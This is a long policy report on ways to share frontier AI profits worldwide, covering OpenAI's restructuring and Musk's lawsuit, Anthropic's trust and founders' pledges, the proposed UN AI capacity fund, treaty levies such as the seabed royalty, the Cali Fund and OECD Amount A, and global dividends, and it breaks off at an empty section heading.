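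The foundation's medical research grants may help people in other countries even when the money goes to American institutions. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets that researchers can share widely. If the data lead to a new drug, patients in Lagos may eventually benefit if they can afford it, but they would not receive a share of the profits.

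The foundation's legal mission is to benefit all of humanity, but American politicians have reasons to want the money spent at home. In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), the Delaware senator praised an arrangement that left a nonprofit "focusing on Americans' best interests" in control. California's memorandum mentions jobs, tax revenue and charitable assets that benefit the people of California.

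### Who could enforce the promise

Elon Musk, a co-founder who had put about $38 million into OpenAI, sued the company and its leaders in 2024. He accused them of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves at the nonprofit's expense. He asked the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and award damages to the nonprofit. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* put the damages sought at $150 billion.

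In May 2026 a jury unanimously found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, while OpenAI argued that he should have known much earlier. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise, and Musk said he would appeal.

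The case therefore leaves open whether a donor who sued in time could win, but it shows how few people were in a position to sue. Musk had also asked California's attorney general for permission to sue on the state's behalf, and the attorney general refused. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* notes that the judge was reluctant to undo a settlement that public officials had negotiated. A time limit of two or three years also makes a promise about the distant future hard to enforce, because a developer can abandon the promise in small steps, none of which seems worth a lawsuit.

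The nonprofit had the most direct claim, since the excess profits would have belonged to it. But its board approved the exchange unanimously, and courts rarely protect an owner from a deal it accepted. If an outside charity had held the right to the excess, OpenAI would have had to buy it back from people with no other role in the company. A Windfall Clause distributor would need the same independence, because directors who also ran the firm could release it from its debt.

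The people the promise was supposed to benefit had no say. Delaware law makes the state's attorney general the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", but she answers only to the voters of a state with about a million people. Someone in Chad who thought 26% was too little could not have sued, voted against her or joined the negotiations.

### Anthropic's trust and pledges

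Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, gave an outside body power over its board but no comparable claim on its profits. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, which describes Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its public offering. The trust could elect directors who favoured giving money away, but it has no large block of shares to sell to fund grants.

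In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He added that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had committed to matching those donations. These sums could be very large, since private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public*.

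However, the pledges do not cover outside investors' earnings. The founders would have to own about a third of Anthropic for 80% of their holdings to equal a 26% stake. Each donor also chooses the cause, so the money might go to malaria nets in Chad or to a university in California.

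## The proposed United Nations fund for AI

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has promoted a plan for a common fund that governments, foundations and companies would pay into. Poorer countries would have a say in how to spend the money, whereas the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders choose for themselves where theirs goes. The fund would still depend on gifts, and nobody appears to have promised one by December 2026.

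### From a recommendation to a target

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed the fund in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Its members served in a personal capacity, so their recommendations committed no government. The fund would collect donations from public and private groups for countries with few resources of their own, according to a summary by GZERO Media. The members thought existing UN funds struggled to raise money from companies, had little expertise in AI, and did not always pay governments directly. Wendy Hall, one of the members, warned that delaying the fund would risk repeating what happened with climate change, according to *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech*.

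Also in September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology. In paragraph 63, they asked Guterres to consult potential contributors, develop "innovative voluntary financing options" and take the advisory body's idea into account, but they did not create the fund. Limiting the options to voluntary financing excluded taxes and treaty charges, and the consultation gave potential donors a say before the General Assembly saw any plan.

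Guterres answered the request in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, usually known by its document number, A/79/966. The request required only a report, and the United Nations now lists it as completed. Guterres announced the $3 billion target in New Delhi in February 2026. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

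Those recommendations do not appear to have come out by late November, when Guterres was still describing the fund as a proposal. The Barbados summit ended with a call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, but Xinhua reported no sum or pledge. The General Assembly does not appear to have voted on the fund.

No government seems to have rejected the fund outright. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He was not rejecting this proposal, because a fund that gives out grants would not control AI. Still, a large American donation looks unlikely. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to UN News Service's *UN Chief Urges Talks On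 Global AI Safety Framework* (2026), and his successor may have other priorities.

A related project, a UN-supported network of training and research centres, has moved faster than the fund. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres by July 2026, and WAM put the number of centres at 27 in November. A government can join the network with a centre of its own, without giving the UN any money.

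### What the money would buy

In A/79/966, Guterres sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity". Countries in tier 0 have weak electricity and internet connections, few trained people and usually no national plan for AI. Those in tier 4 train the largest models. The fund would mainly help countries move from tier 0 to tier 1, where universities or government bodies have basic computing power and try out AI in health, education or farming.

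To start developing and using AI for its own purposes, a country needs what Guterres calls *minimum irreducible AI capacity*. This consists of some computing power, local data, trained people and existing models they can adapt. The country also needs a national strategy, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024, and ties to researchers and governments elsewhere. With these, a health ministry could test a diagnostic tool in a local language, and officials would know enough to write sensible rules for it.

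Guterres expects the minimum to be of similar size in most countries, but A/79/966 gives no figure for it in chips, staff or dollars, so it is hard to judge whether the fund would be large enough. He suggests starting with $1 billion to $3 billion to support a first group of countries over two to four years. Most recipients would probably come from the 92 states that the UN classes as least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing countries. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among all 92, each would receive about $33 million.

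At $30,000 for a high-end AI chip, $33 million would buy about 1,100 chips, with nothing left for electricity or engineers. Frontier developers use hundreds of thousands of chips. Each country would get more if the fund started with a smaller group, and Guterres suggests that the poorest countries keep only a little computing power at home and rent the rest through the cloud. Either way, the money could pay for adapting a model but would fall far short of the cost of building a frontier one.

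A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would run the fund. Independent experts would assess proposals, and smaller donors and civil society could comment through a separate advisory group. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions, and close once it had met its goals. A/79/966 does not specify how many votes each side would have on the committee. Donors would have influence beyond their votes, because they could stop paying.

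Guterres also suggests paying some grants in stages, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. A country would set targets, such as training a certain number of specialists, and receive more money as it met them.

### How the fund would raise money

Governments and charitable foundations would provide most of the money. Guterres lists several other sources, some of which would finance AI projects alongside the fund:

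| Option | Who would provide the money | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Core contributions | Governments and foundations | Donors pay grants into a common pool |
| Technology transaction contribution | A group of large technology platforms | Members donate perhaps 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions |
| Digital asset contribution | Cryptocurrency exchanges and blockchain services | Companies donate a small amount on each transaction |
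| Co-financing | Multilateral development banks | Banks add loans to the fund's grants |
| AI development bonds | Investors at first, then donor governments | Investors buy bonds, and donors repay them over many years |
| Debt swaps | Creditor governments | Creditors cancel debt if the borrower spends an equivalent amount on AI capacity |
| Blended finance | Donors and private investors | Grants reduce the risk for people who invest in local AI companies |
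| Loan securitisation | International funding bodies | They turn local banks' AI loans into securities, and the banks agree to finance more projects |

Only the core contributions and the two transaction schemes would bring in new money that nobody has to repay. Development bank loans would add to the debts of countries that may already owe too much. Blended finance and securitisation need businesses that earn a return, and Guterres accepts that they will probably work only after a country has the minimum capacity.

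The bonds would copy a scheme for vaccines. Governments made binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sold bonds backed by those pledges. The proceeds went at once to Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccination in poor countries, and nearly doubled its funding in its first five years. Such bonds bring forward money that donors have already promised, at the cost of interest. They suit vaccines better than data centres, because a vaccinated child stays protected for years, while donors could still be paying for AI chips long after the chips were obsolete.

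A debt swap may also help less than it seems to. Suppose a government owes $100 million, and its creditor cancels the debt in return for $100 million of spending on AI. The money stays in the country, but the government has no more to spend on clinics than before. The swap helps most if the government wanted to spend that much on AI anyway.

The transaction contribution is the option in A/79/966 that comes closest to a share of the industry's income. Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had revenue of about $2 trillion in their 2025 financial years. If they donated at the suggested rates on all of it, they would raise between about $200 million and $1 billion a year, and would take three to fifteen years to reach $3 billion. The total could be larger if the contribution also covered other merchants' sales through Amazon.

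Guterres cites two examples of small charges that have raised large sums. The first is a charge on airline tickets, which has brought in more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. The second is the charge that finances universal service funds, which pay to extend telephone and internet networks. But France requires airlines to collect its ticket charge, and governments commonly require telecoms companies to pay into universal service funds. The examples therefore show how much a small compulsory charge can raise, but they are weak evidence of how many technology companies would pay voluntarily.

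### How large $3 billion is

In New Delhi, Guterres described the $3 billion target as "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That is true of any company with annual revenue above $300 billion. The target is 0.4% of Amazon's 2025 revenue of about $717 billion, and about 0.7% of Apple's or Alphabet's.

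For some large technology companies, $3 billion is more than 1% of annual revenue. When Guterres spoke, Microsoft's latest full-year revenue was about $282 billion, so $3 billion was slightly more than 1% of it. For Meta, it would be about 1.5%. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so $3 billion would be 7.5% of a year's revenue at that rate.

Comparing the target with revenue also makes it look more affordable than it is, because a company has to pay its costs before it can give anything away. The target would be about 1.9% of Alphabet's pre-tax profit for 2025. That is still affordable, especially as Guterres was asking many donors for a starting sum and comparing it with what one company earns in a year.

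The illustrative Windfall Clause would raise a similar amount if Alphabet, Nvidia and Apple signed. Based on their latest annual profits, they would together owe about $820 million a year, and would pass $3 billion in less than four years. They would owe far more if their profits grew to the size the clause was designed for, whereas the UN fund would receive more only if donors chose to give more.

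### What similar funds have raised

The UN already has a small fund for digital projects, including AI governance. It started in 2023 and had commitments of $8.6 million by March 2026, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), though it may have received less than that. The proposed AI fund's target is about 350 times the amount committed. The largest commitment was $2 million, and the listed donors do not include the United States, China or any frontier AI developer.

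The comparison is a little unfair, because the Digital Cooperation Fund pays for staff, meetings and technical guidance, which cost much less than computing power. But the fund seeks money from many of the same governments and foundations. In 2026 it was trying to raise $4 million for a project on the safe design of digital public services.

Donors have given much more to health funds. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, or nearly $3 billion a year, which is about as much as the AI fund hopes to raise initially. Its donors were responding to diseases that were killing millions of people, and they could count the patients who received treatment. Donors to the AI fund would have fewer results to point to, at least at first.

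Other AI programmes have announced large sums. In 2025, an African summit resolved to set up a $60 billion fund for AI across the continent. Guterres observed that several recent announcements of this kind did not clearly identify where the money would come from. In February 2026, the African Development Bank and the UN's development programme launched a scheme that aims to coordinate $1 billion a year for a decade, according to iAfrica's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery*. This sum is also a target, and the partners are still inviting investors to join.

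The United Arab Emirates announced $1 billion for AI in Africa in November 2025 and has begun to spend it. A year later, an official said more than 10% was being deployed, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The official represented the country's export finance office, which can lend to foreign governments that buy Emirati products. African countries may gain useful technology, and Emirati companies gain customers, so the UAE has a reason to pay that a donor to a UN fund would not have.

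### Why the fund asks so little

The fund would take no share of AI profits, and developers would have no duty to contribute. Its grants would be paid in stages, with a country receiving more money as it built up its AI capacity, though at a level far below the frontier. A nonproliferation bargain, by contrast, would require recipients to hold back from building AI.

UN members can agree to such a fund more easily than to a tax, because no government has to pay. A government that dislikes the idea can let others go ahead. The fund would also need no new treaty. Unlike the Windfall Clause, it could pay out large sums before anyone earns windfall profits.

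A small grant could also help a country win a larger share of AI profits later. Guterres argues that countries need some technical ability to participate meaningfully in talks on AI rules. A finance ministry that understands how AI companies make money would also be better able to negotiate over taxing them. This is probably the best argument for starting with the basics, provided that governments don't treat the fund as a substitute for that larger share.

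The record since 2024 weakens the case for keeping the fund voluntary. Governments could endorse the search for financing options at no cost, and they have been free to ignore the results. Donors might also move money from existing aid budgets and call it a contribution to the fund. Poor countries would then have more computing power but less money for other needs.

Even a fully funded version would not change who owns AI. The fund aims to put a floor under the AI divide, so the case for it, like the human-rights argument for sharing, ends once everyone has enough. A country that had reached tier 1 would have no further claim under the fund's original purpose, even if a few companies became many times richer. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, told the Security Council that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", The Straits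 Times reported. A grant to adapt an American or Chinese model would make her country a more skilful user but give it no stake in the company that built the model.

Guterres presents the fund as good business for the industry. In A/79/966, he argues that spending on AI capacity is an investment, because neglected regions will become new markets. He also suggests that companies could offer services at cost or below the market price in exchange for access to those markets and their talent. That may persuade some companies to contribute. But if Chad spent its $33 million on foreign chips, cloud services and model licences, much of the money would go back to the companies whose profits the other schemes are meant to share.

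## Taxes and treaty levies that would make sharing compulsory

Companies can decline to sign a Windfall Clause, and governments can endorse the UN fund without contributing to it. Only a state can force an unwilling developer to pay. For most frontier developers, that state is the United States, whose politicians answer to Americans rather than to people in other countries.

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a tax would have advantages over their clause. A tax passed by an elected legislature has more legitimacy than a private contract, and firms may be more likely to pay it because a state has more power over them than a distributor of windfall profits would. They prefer the clause for now mainly because they see no political prospect of a tax whose proceeds would be shared worldwide. They also worry that if governments wait until a firm has windfall profits, the firm will have enormous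 sums to spend on lobbying against the tax. A clause signed early would already be in force, though the firm could still try to undermine it.

A national tax mainly benefits the country that collects it, so other countries must find their own ways to tax the firm, and some will be unable to. A host government could send some of the money abroad, but O'Keefe and colleagues observe that governments often fund projects at home even when projects abroad would do more good per dollar. The United States spent about 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid before it cut its aid programmes in 2025.

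A treaty could oblige host countries to pass money on, or let other countries tax the firm themselves. Governments have tried versions of both.

### Oil beyond 200 nautical miles

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives coastal states the right to the oil and minerals of their continental shelves. Where a shelf extends more than 200 nautical miles from the coast, Article 82 requires the state to pay the International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental body, for what it extracts beyond that limit. The Authority must share the money among the convention's members, with particular regard to the least developed and landlocked countries. Developing countries that are net importers of the resource are exempt from paying.

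Nothing is due on a site for its first five years of production. In the sixth year the charge is 1% of the "value or volume of production", as quoted in Sodir's *United Nations convention on the law of the sea Article 82*. It then rises by one percentage point a year to 7% in the twelfth year and stays there. BOE Report presumes that the free years let operators recover their development costs. If a site produced the same value every year for 20 years, payments would total 4.2% of that value. The actual share would probably be lower, because oil fields tend to produce most in their early years.

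Because the charge applies to production, a company cannot reduce it by reporting higher costs. OpenAI would have to pay a similar charge on AI revenue despite its losses. At its rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026, a 7% charge would come to about $2.8 billion a year, almost the whole target of the UN fund.

Article 82 binds every member of the convention, but it has raised no money in more than four decades because no project has reached the point where payment is due. The first to pay is likely to be Bay du Nord, a deepwater oil project off Newfoundland led by the Norwegian company Equinor. When the company was still called Statoil, the Seabed Authority's legal counsel told gCaptain that its Canadian field would probably be the first. Equinor expects to make its final investment decision in 2027, so no money will arrive before the 2030s.

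Provincial officials think the charge could reach $1 billion, presumably in Canadian dollars, according to CP24's *Ottawa agrees to cover Bay du Nord oil project's UN fees* (2026). The offshore regulator had warned companies about the charge when they bid for exploration rights, but in March 2026 the federal government agreed to pay it. Danielle LaBrash of the International Institute for Sustainable Development called this a subsidy to an oil company. Canada is free to do this because the convention places the duty on the state. Terrell explains in *International Royalties on the Extended Continental Shelf* that the state must then decide who within the country bears the cost. The recipients get the same sum either way, but a similar levy on frontier states could leave AI developers' profits untouched.

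According to BOE Report, coastal states accepted the Article 82 charge in exchange for a broad definition of the continental shelf, which favoured countries such as Canada. They gained secure rights to a large area of seabed and promised a small share of income they would not receive for decades. Frontier states already have legal authority over their AI companies, so the rest of the world would have to offer them something else to accept a similar charge.

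### How industrial states rewrote the mining rules

The deep seabed lies beyond every country's shelf, and the convention calls its minerals the common heritage of mankind. The 1982 rules for mining it went much further than Article 82. Each applicant had to identify two sites, and the Authority would reserve one of them for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Members would help finance the Enterprise's first mine, and other miners would have to sell it their technology on fair commercial terms. A limit on seabed output would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

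Miners would also pay $1 million a year from the start of the contract. Once they were producing, they could choose between two formulas. The first was a charge of 5% of the metal's value for ten years and 12% afterwards. The second combined a charge of 2%, later 4%, with 35% to 70% of net proceeds.

President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention, and most other industrial states did not ratify it. By 1993 enough countries had joined for it to take effect, but nearly all of them were developing countries, which lacked the money and technology to mine the deep seabed. To bring in the rest, governments adopted another agreement in July 1994 that overrode the disputed rules. It removed the compulsory sale of technology, the limit on output, the duty to finance the Enterprise and the $1 million fee before production. It also scrapped the schedule of charges and required future rates to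 fall within the range that miners pay on land. Finally, it guaranteed the world's largest economy a seat on the Authority's council if that country joined.

Germany, Japan, France and the United Kingdom had all joined by 1997. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for deep-sea mining under American law, outside the Authority's system.

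The 1994 agreement brought in most of the industrial states, but poorer countries have received no mining revenue from it because nobody is yet mining the deep seabed commercially under the Authority's rules. Its members have not settled how much miners should pay. The German Environment Agency's report *The benefit sharing regime of the International Seabed Authority* (2025) criticises the Authority's work on the payments and proposes alternatives. Negotiators of an AI levy could face a similar choice, since terms that would raise substantial revenue may keep the frontier states out. Even softer terms may not bring in the United States.

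### The Cali Fund for genetic data

Scientists publish the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes in free databases, and companies use them to develop drugs, cosmetics and crops. Older treaty rules require permission to collect a physical sample but do not clearly cover downloaded sequences. It is also hard to tell which country a company would owe, because only 16% of sequences in the three main linked databases include their country of origin, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). AI developers similarly build their products from other people's work when they train models on their writing.

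In November 2024, members of the UN biodiversity convention decided to stop tracing individual genetic sequences and ask whole industries to pay. The convention's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024) applies to companies that use such data and pass at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. These companies "should" pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue into the Cali Fund each year. The money is for conservation in developing countries, and at least half should support Indigenous peoples and local communities. The listed industries include AI services related to genetic data, so a company that sells a protein-design model trained on public sequences might be expected to contribute.

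The two rates produce the same payment when profit is 10% of revenue. Companies with higher profit margins pay less if they choose the revenue rate. Zero Carbon Analytics, a research group, calculated that the 15 largest drug companies would have owed $756 million on their 2025 results, according to UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target*. Their combined profits were about $161 billion, so 1% of profit would have been more than twice as much.

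By the end of 2025, the Cali Fund had received $1,000 from a British company, TierraViva AI. It earned $7 in interest and paid a $10 administration fee, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). By 10 November 2026, five small companies had paid a total of $10,588, Asianet Newsable reported. The fund's designers had hoped for about $1 billion a year. A London School of Economics study identified 21,690 companies that might contribute and estimated that they would pay about $3.65 billion a year if all of them did.

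The 2024 decision calls the rates "indicative" and only invites governments to encourage payment. As of October 2026, no country had passed or was discussing a law to do so, according to policy adviser Pakhi Das, quoted in The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told the newspaper that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't.

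The companies also want to know how recipients will use the money, and they want national governments to accept the fund's certificates so that companies do not pay twice. The drug industry's international federation adds that not every medicine depends on genetic data. These are reasonable points about the fund's design, but a company that can refuse to pay without penalty has little reason to help resolve them.

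Governments were due to set final rates and thresholds at their summit in Armenia in October 2026. They reaffirmed the provisional rates instead, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*, and left many of the remaining rules for 2028. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that rich countries also missed their promised target of raising at least $20 billion a year for nature in poorer countries by 2025.

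### Amount A and the right to tax customers' spending

A country can normally tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there. An American developer can therefore sell subscriptions in Nairobi while paying nearly all its profit tax elsewhere. Amount A was meant to change this. It was part of a plan that more than 130 governments backed in October 2021, after negotiations at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

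The rule would have covered companies with annual revenue above €20 billion and a pre-tax profit margin above 10%, except in mining, oil extraction and regulated financial services. Each company's home and host countries would have kept the right to tax profits up to 10% of revenue, along with three-quarters of the rest. The countries where it had customers would have gained the right to tax the remaining quarter, in proportion to its sales in each.

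Take a company with $400 billion in revenue, about as much as Alphabet had in 2025, and $130 billion in profit. A margin of 10% comes to $40 billion, which leaves $90 billion above it. The amount to reallocate is

0.25 × ($130 billion − 0.10 × $400 billion) = $22.5 billion

This is the profit that customers' countries could tax, and the tax they collected would be much less. If they all taxed it at 25%, they would raise about $5.6 billion. A country with 1% of the company's sales would collect about $56 million. One with 0.01%, which might be more than Chad's share, would collect about $560,000. Amount A would have divided the profit according to where customers spent their money, and poor countries spend little on AI. Further adjustments would have reduced the share of countries that already taxed much of the company's profit.

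Applied to the same company, the other formulas give very different results:

| Formula | Annual payment | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 82's full rate, applied to revenue | $28 billion | Members of the treaty, with particular regard to the poorest |
| Amount A, with a 25% tax rate | $5.6 billion, largely offset by lower tax elsewhere | Countries where the customers are |
| Cali Fund rates | $0.4 billion on revenue, or $1.3 billion on profit | Conservation, chiefly in developing countries |
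| Illustrative Windfall Clause | $0.13 billion | The distributor |

The Windfall Clause produces the smallest payment because this company's profit is barely above 0.1% of gross world product. The $28 billion is more than a fifth of the company's profit, so oil royalties may be a poor guide to what other industries could pay.

The OECD estimated that Amount A would move the right to tax about $200 billion of profit a year and increase tax revenue worldwide by between $17 billion and $32 billion. The increase would have come mostly from moving profits out of countries that taxed them lightly. OpenAI would have been exempt as long as it made a loss.

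### The American veto

Governments published the text of a binding treaty for Amount A in October 2023. It could take effect only after at least 30 states, together holding 600 of 999 points, had ratified it. Negotiators had assigned the points according to where the affected companies had their headquarters. The United States held 486, so all the other countries, with 513 combined, could not bring the treaty into force without it.

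Negotiators had a sound reason for this rule, because a company would be taxed twice on the same profit if its home country did not reduce its own tax to make room for the new ones. But the rule also allowed the United States, whose companies would supply much of the money, to block the treaty. American ratification required two-thirds of the Senate, where Republicans opposed the plan. Governments missed their June 2024 deadline to open the treaty for signature. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States.

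Some poorer countries also had doubts about the plan, and Kenya and Nigeria declined to back it in 2021. Countries that joined would have had to give up their own taxes on digital services in return for a share that many of them considered small.

The other half of the OECD plan, a global minimum tax of 15% on groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million, did take effect in many countries. If an American developer records $10 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, its tax there is $1 billion below the minimum, ignoring deductions for staff and equipment. That country can collect the difference. Under the original rules, if neither it nor the United States did so, other countries where the group operated could.

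In January 2026, governments in the OECD talks agreed that these other countries would not collect the tax from American groups, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum taxes. Congress had threatened to tax investors from countries that it accused of taxing American companies unfairly, but dropped the proposal in June 2025 after the other G7 governments accepted the exemption in principle.

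American groups still owe any minimum tax that a country charges on profits recorded within its borders. This helps countries such as Ireland, where technology companies record large profits, but does little for Kenya, whose residents may pay for an AI system while the profit is recorded elsewhere. The arrangement suggests that the United States would seek a similar exemption from any international AI levy, and that its allies might grant one to avoid a trade dispute.

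### Taxing without the United States

Developing countries had long complained that rich countries dominated the OECD talks, and in 2023 African governments led a successful push to move tax negotiations to the United Nations, where every country has a vote. The General Assembly approved the terms for a new tax convention in December 2024 by 119 votes to 9, with the United States among the opponents. American negotiators walked out in February 2025. The remaining governments are drafting the convention and two protocols, one of them on taxing services sold across borders, and are due to finish in 2027.

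That protocol could matter for AI, because subscriptions and model access are services that companies sell from abroad. A government might, for example, require a local bank that buys an AI service to withhold part of the payment as tax. The convention would bind only countries that ratified it, so the United States would not have to give its companies credit for the tax. The protocol also could not by itself override existing tax treaties between the United States and other countries.

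Some countries already tax foreign digital companies on their local sales. Kenya assumes that such a company earns a profit of 10% on its Kenyan sales and taxes that profit at 30%, so the tax is 3% of sales. The company cannot avoid the tax by reporting a loss or moving its profit abroad. It may pass the tax on to its customers, however, in which case Kenyans would be paying much of their own share of AI's profits.

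Retaliation is another risk. Canada planned a 3% tax on large companies' digital revenue, and American companies owed their first payments on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Canada abandoned it the day before the payments were due. A country that depends less on American trade might have kept the tax, but many poorer countries have less bargaining power than Canada.

### Taxes on tokens, chips and shares

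Politicians and AI companies have also suggested taxes aimed at AI itself. In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a "token tax" in an interview with Axios. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers often charge by the token. Amodei suggested that perhaps 3% of the revenue go to the government, which would redistribute it. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI would pay about $1.2 billion a year.

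| Levy | Recent version | Would money leave the taxing country? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Amodei's suggestion of about 3% of AI revenue (2025) | No provision for it |
| Automation | Senator Bernie Sanders's "robot tax" on large companies, to help displaced American workers (2025) | No |
| Computing | A 25% American charge on certain advanced AI chips, including chips bound for China (2026) | No; the US Treasury keeps it |
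| Excess profits | A higher tax rate on profits above a normal return | Only if a law or treaty assigned a share abroad |
| Equity | National wealth funds with stakes in AI, among the ideas Anthropic published in 2025 | No; a national fund serves its own citizens |
| Industry contributions | Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund, to pay for American training and infrastructure (2025) | No |

The chip charge is the only one of these that a government has put into practice. Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to Chinese customers on condition that the United States received a quarter of the proceeds. He imposed the charge as a tariff in January 2026. Chinese buyers may pay some of it through higher prices, so the levy could even take money from another country.

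The choice of what to tax affects how easily a developer can avoid paying. A tax on computing in one country gives companies a reason to build their next data centre elsewhere, and it raises the cost of everything that runs on the chips, including useful research. An excess-profits tax in principle avoids raising that cost, because a company pays only after covering its costs and earning a normal return. But like the Windfall Clause, it collects nothing from developers that reinvest all they earn. A government that takes shares in developers has a stake in those companies too, though it also takes on the risk that they fail.

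Customers move less readily than data centres, so a token tax that each country collected from its own users would be harder to avoid. It would also be the simplest way to spread the revenue without asking the United States to send money abroad. But its proceeds would be as uneven as those of Amount A. If Chad accounted for 0.01% of OpenAI's sales, a 3% tax would raise about $120,000 a year there.

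To give poor countries more than their share of sales, a government that taxed AI would have to reserve part of the revenue for them. For instance, a law could set aside a tenth of a token tax for a common fund, which would raise about $120 million a year from OpenAI at its recent revenue. A later legislature could repeal that law. A treaty would make repeal harder, but the United States has stayed out of the seabed convention and rejected Amount A, and both would have required less of it than a global fund would.

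## Global dividends: who would be paid and how much

A *global dividend* would take money raised for the world through a contract, treaty or shareholding and pay it directly and regularly to individuals, wherever they live. Yelizarova argues for one in *The Missing Institution*. She is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, an organisation that works on AI's economic effects. She sees the payment as a return on shared knowledge, not charity, and suggests a trade in which AI companies get the copyright exemptions they want and everyone else gets an income.

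### Who would hold the money

In an appendix, O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors for the money from a Windfall Clause. Only one of them would pay individuals.

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be a committee of experts in fields such as public health and economics who would make grants to the projects that improved welfare most for the money. Most of the safeguards are meant to stop bribery and political pressure. The members would live in different countries and vote anonymously, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own nation. Caps on each grant and on each country's total would limit the damage if someone corrupted a member.

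The AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to problems in health, the environment and infrastructure. An oversight board of governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives would set up the teams and close those that did badly. A firm could pay part of what it owed by supplying its own AI systems to teams that asked for them, so the drafters would have to agree on a price for that access. If a firm deducted $1 billion for access that cost it $100 million to provide, it would avoid $900 million of its obligation.

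The design closest to a global dividend is a trust in which every living person, or every adult, is an equal beneficiary. O'Keefe and colleagues call it the Windfall Trust, a name that Yelizarova's organisation now shares. The trustees could pay the money out or invest it for later beneficiaries. Beneficiaries could sue them for mismanagement, but the trust, like any distributor, would still need an outside body to oversee its managers.

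The Windfall Trust helped survey 1,041 people in 64 countries about how a global AI fund should work. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, 52% wanted a small team of experts to run the fund at first, and 69% wanted a large representative council once it reached global scale. 48% wanted the council's members chosen for expertise, while 34% wanted them elected. Two-thirds of respondents were under 35. The survey recruited people online, so it provides little evidence of what people without internet access want, though many of them would be among the first recipients of a fund for the poor.

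### Paying out or saving

The best-known public dividend is Alaska's. The state pays its residents out of oil revenue, typically between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, according to Yelizarova. Residents have no ownership rights in the fund, so the state can cut or pause the payment in a budget crisis. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from a fund built on casino revenue, and tribal law protects their right to the money.

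A global distributor would have to decide how much to save. Suppose a firm owed $245 billion a year, as it would under the illustrative windfall function if it earned 2% of gross world product. The distributor could pay out all the money each year, giving each of the world's 8.2 billion people about $30. Or it could invest the money and pay out only the returns. If the investments earned 4% a year after inflation, the first dividend would be about $1.20 and would reach $30 after 25 years of payments. The dividend would then continue even if the firm's profits disappeared.

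If a fund saves its money, people who are poor now give up payments for the sake of later recipients who may be richer. But saving would help payments continue if competitors ended the windfall within a few years, and a family cannot plan around a payment that might stop. A fund could compromise by paying out more at first and saving more as the poorest recipients' incomes rose.

### Finding the recipients

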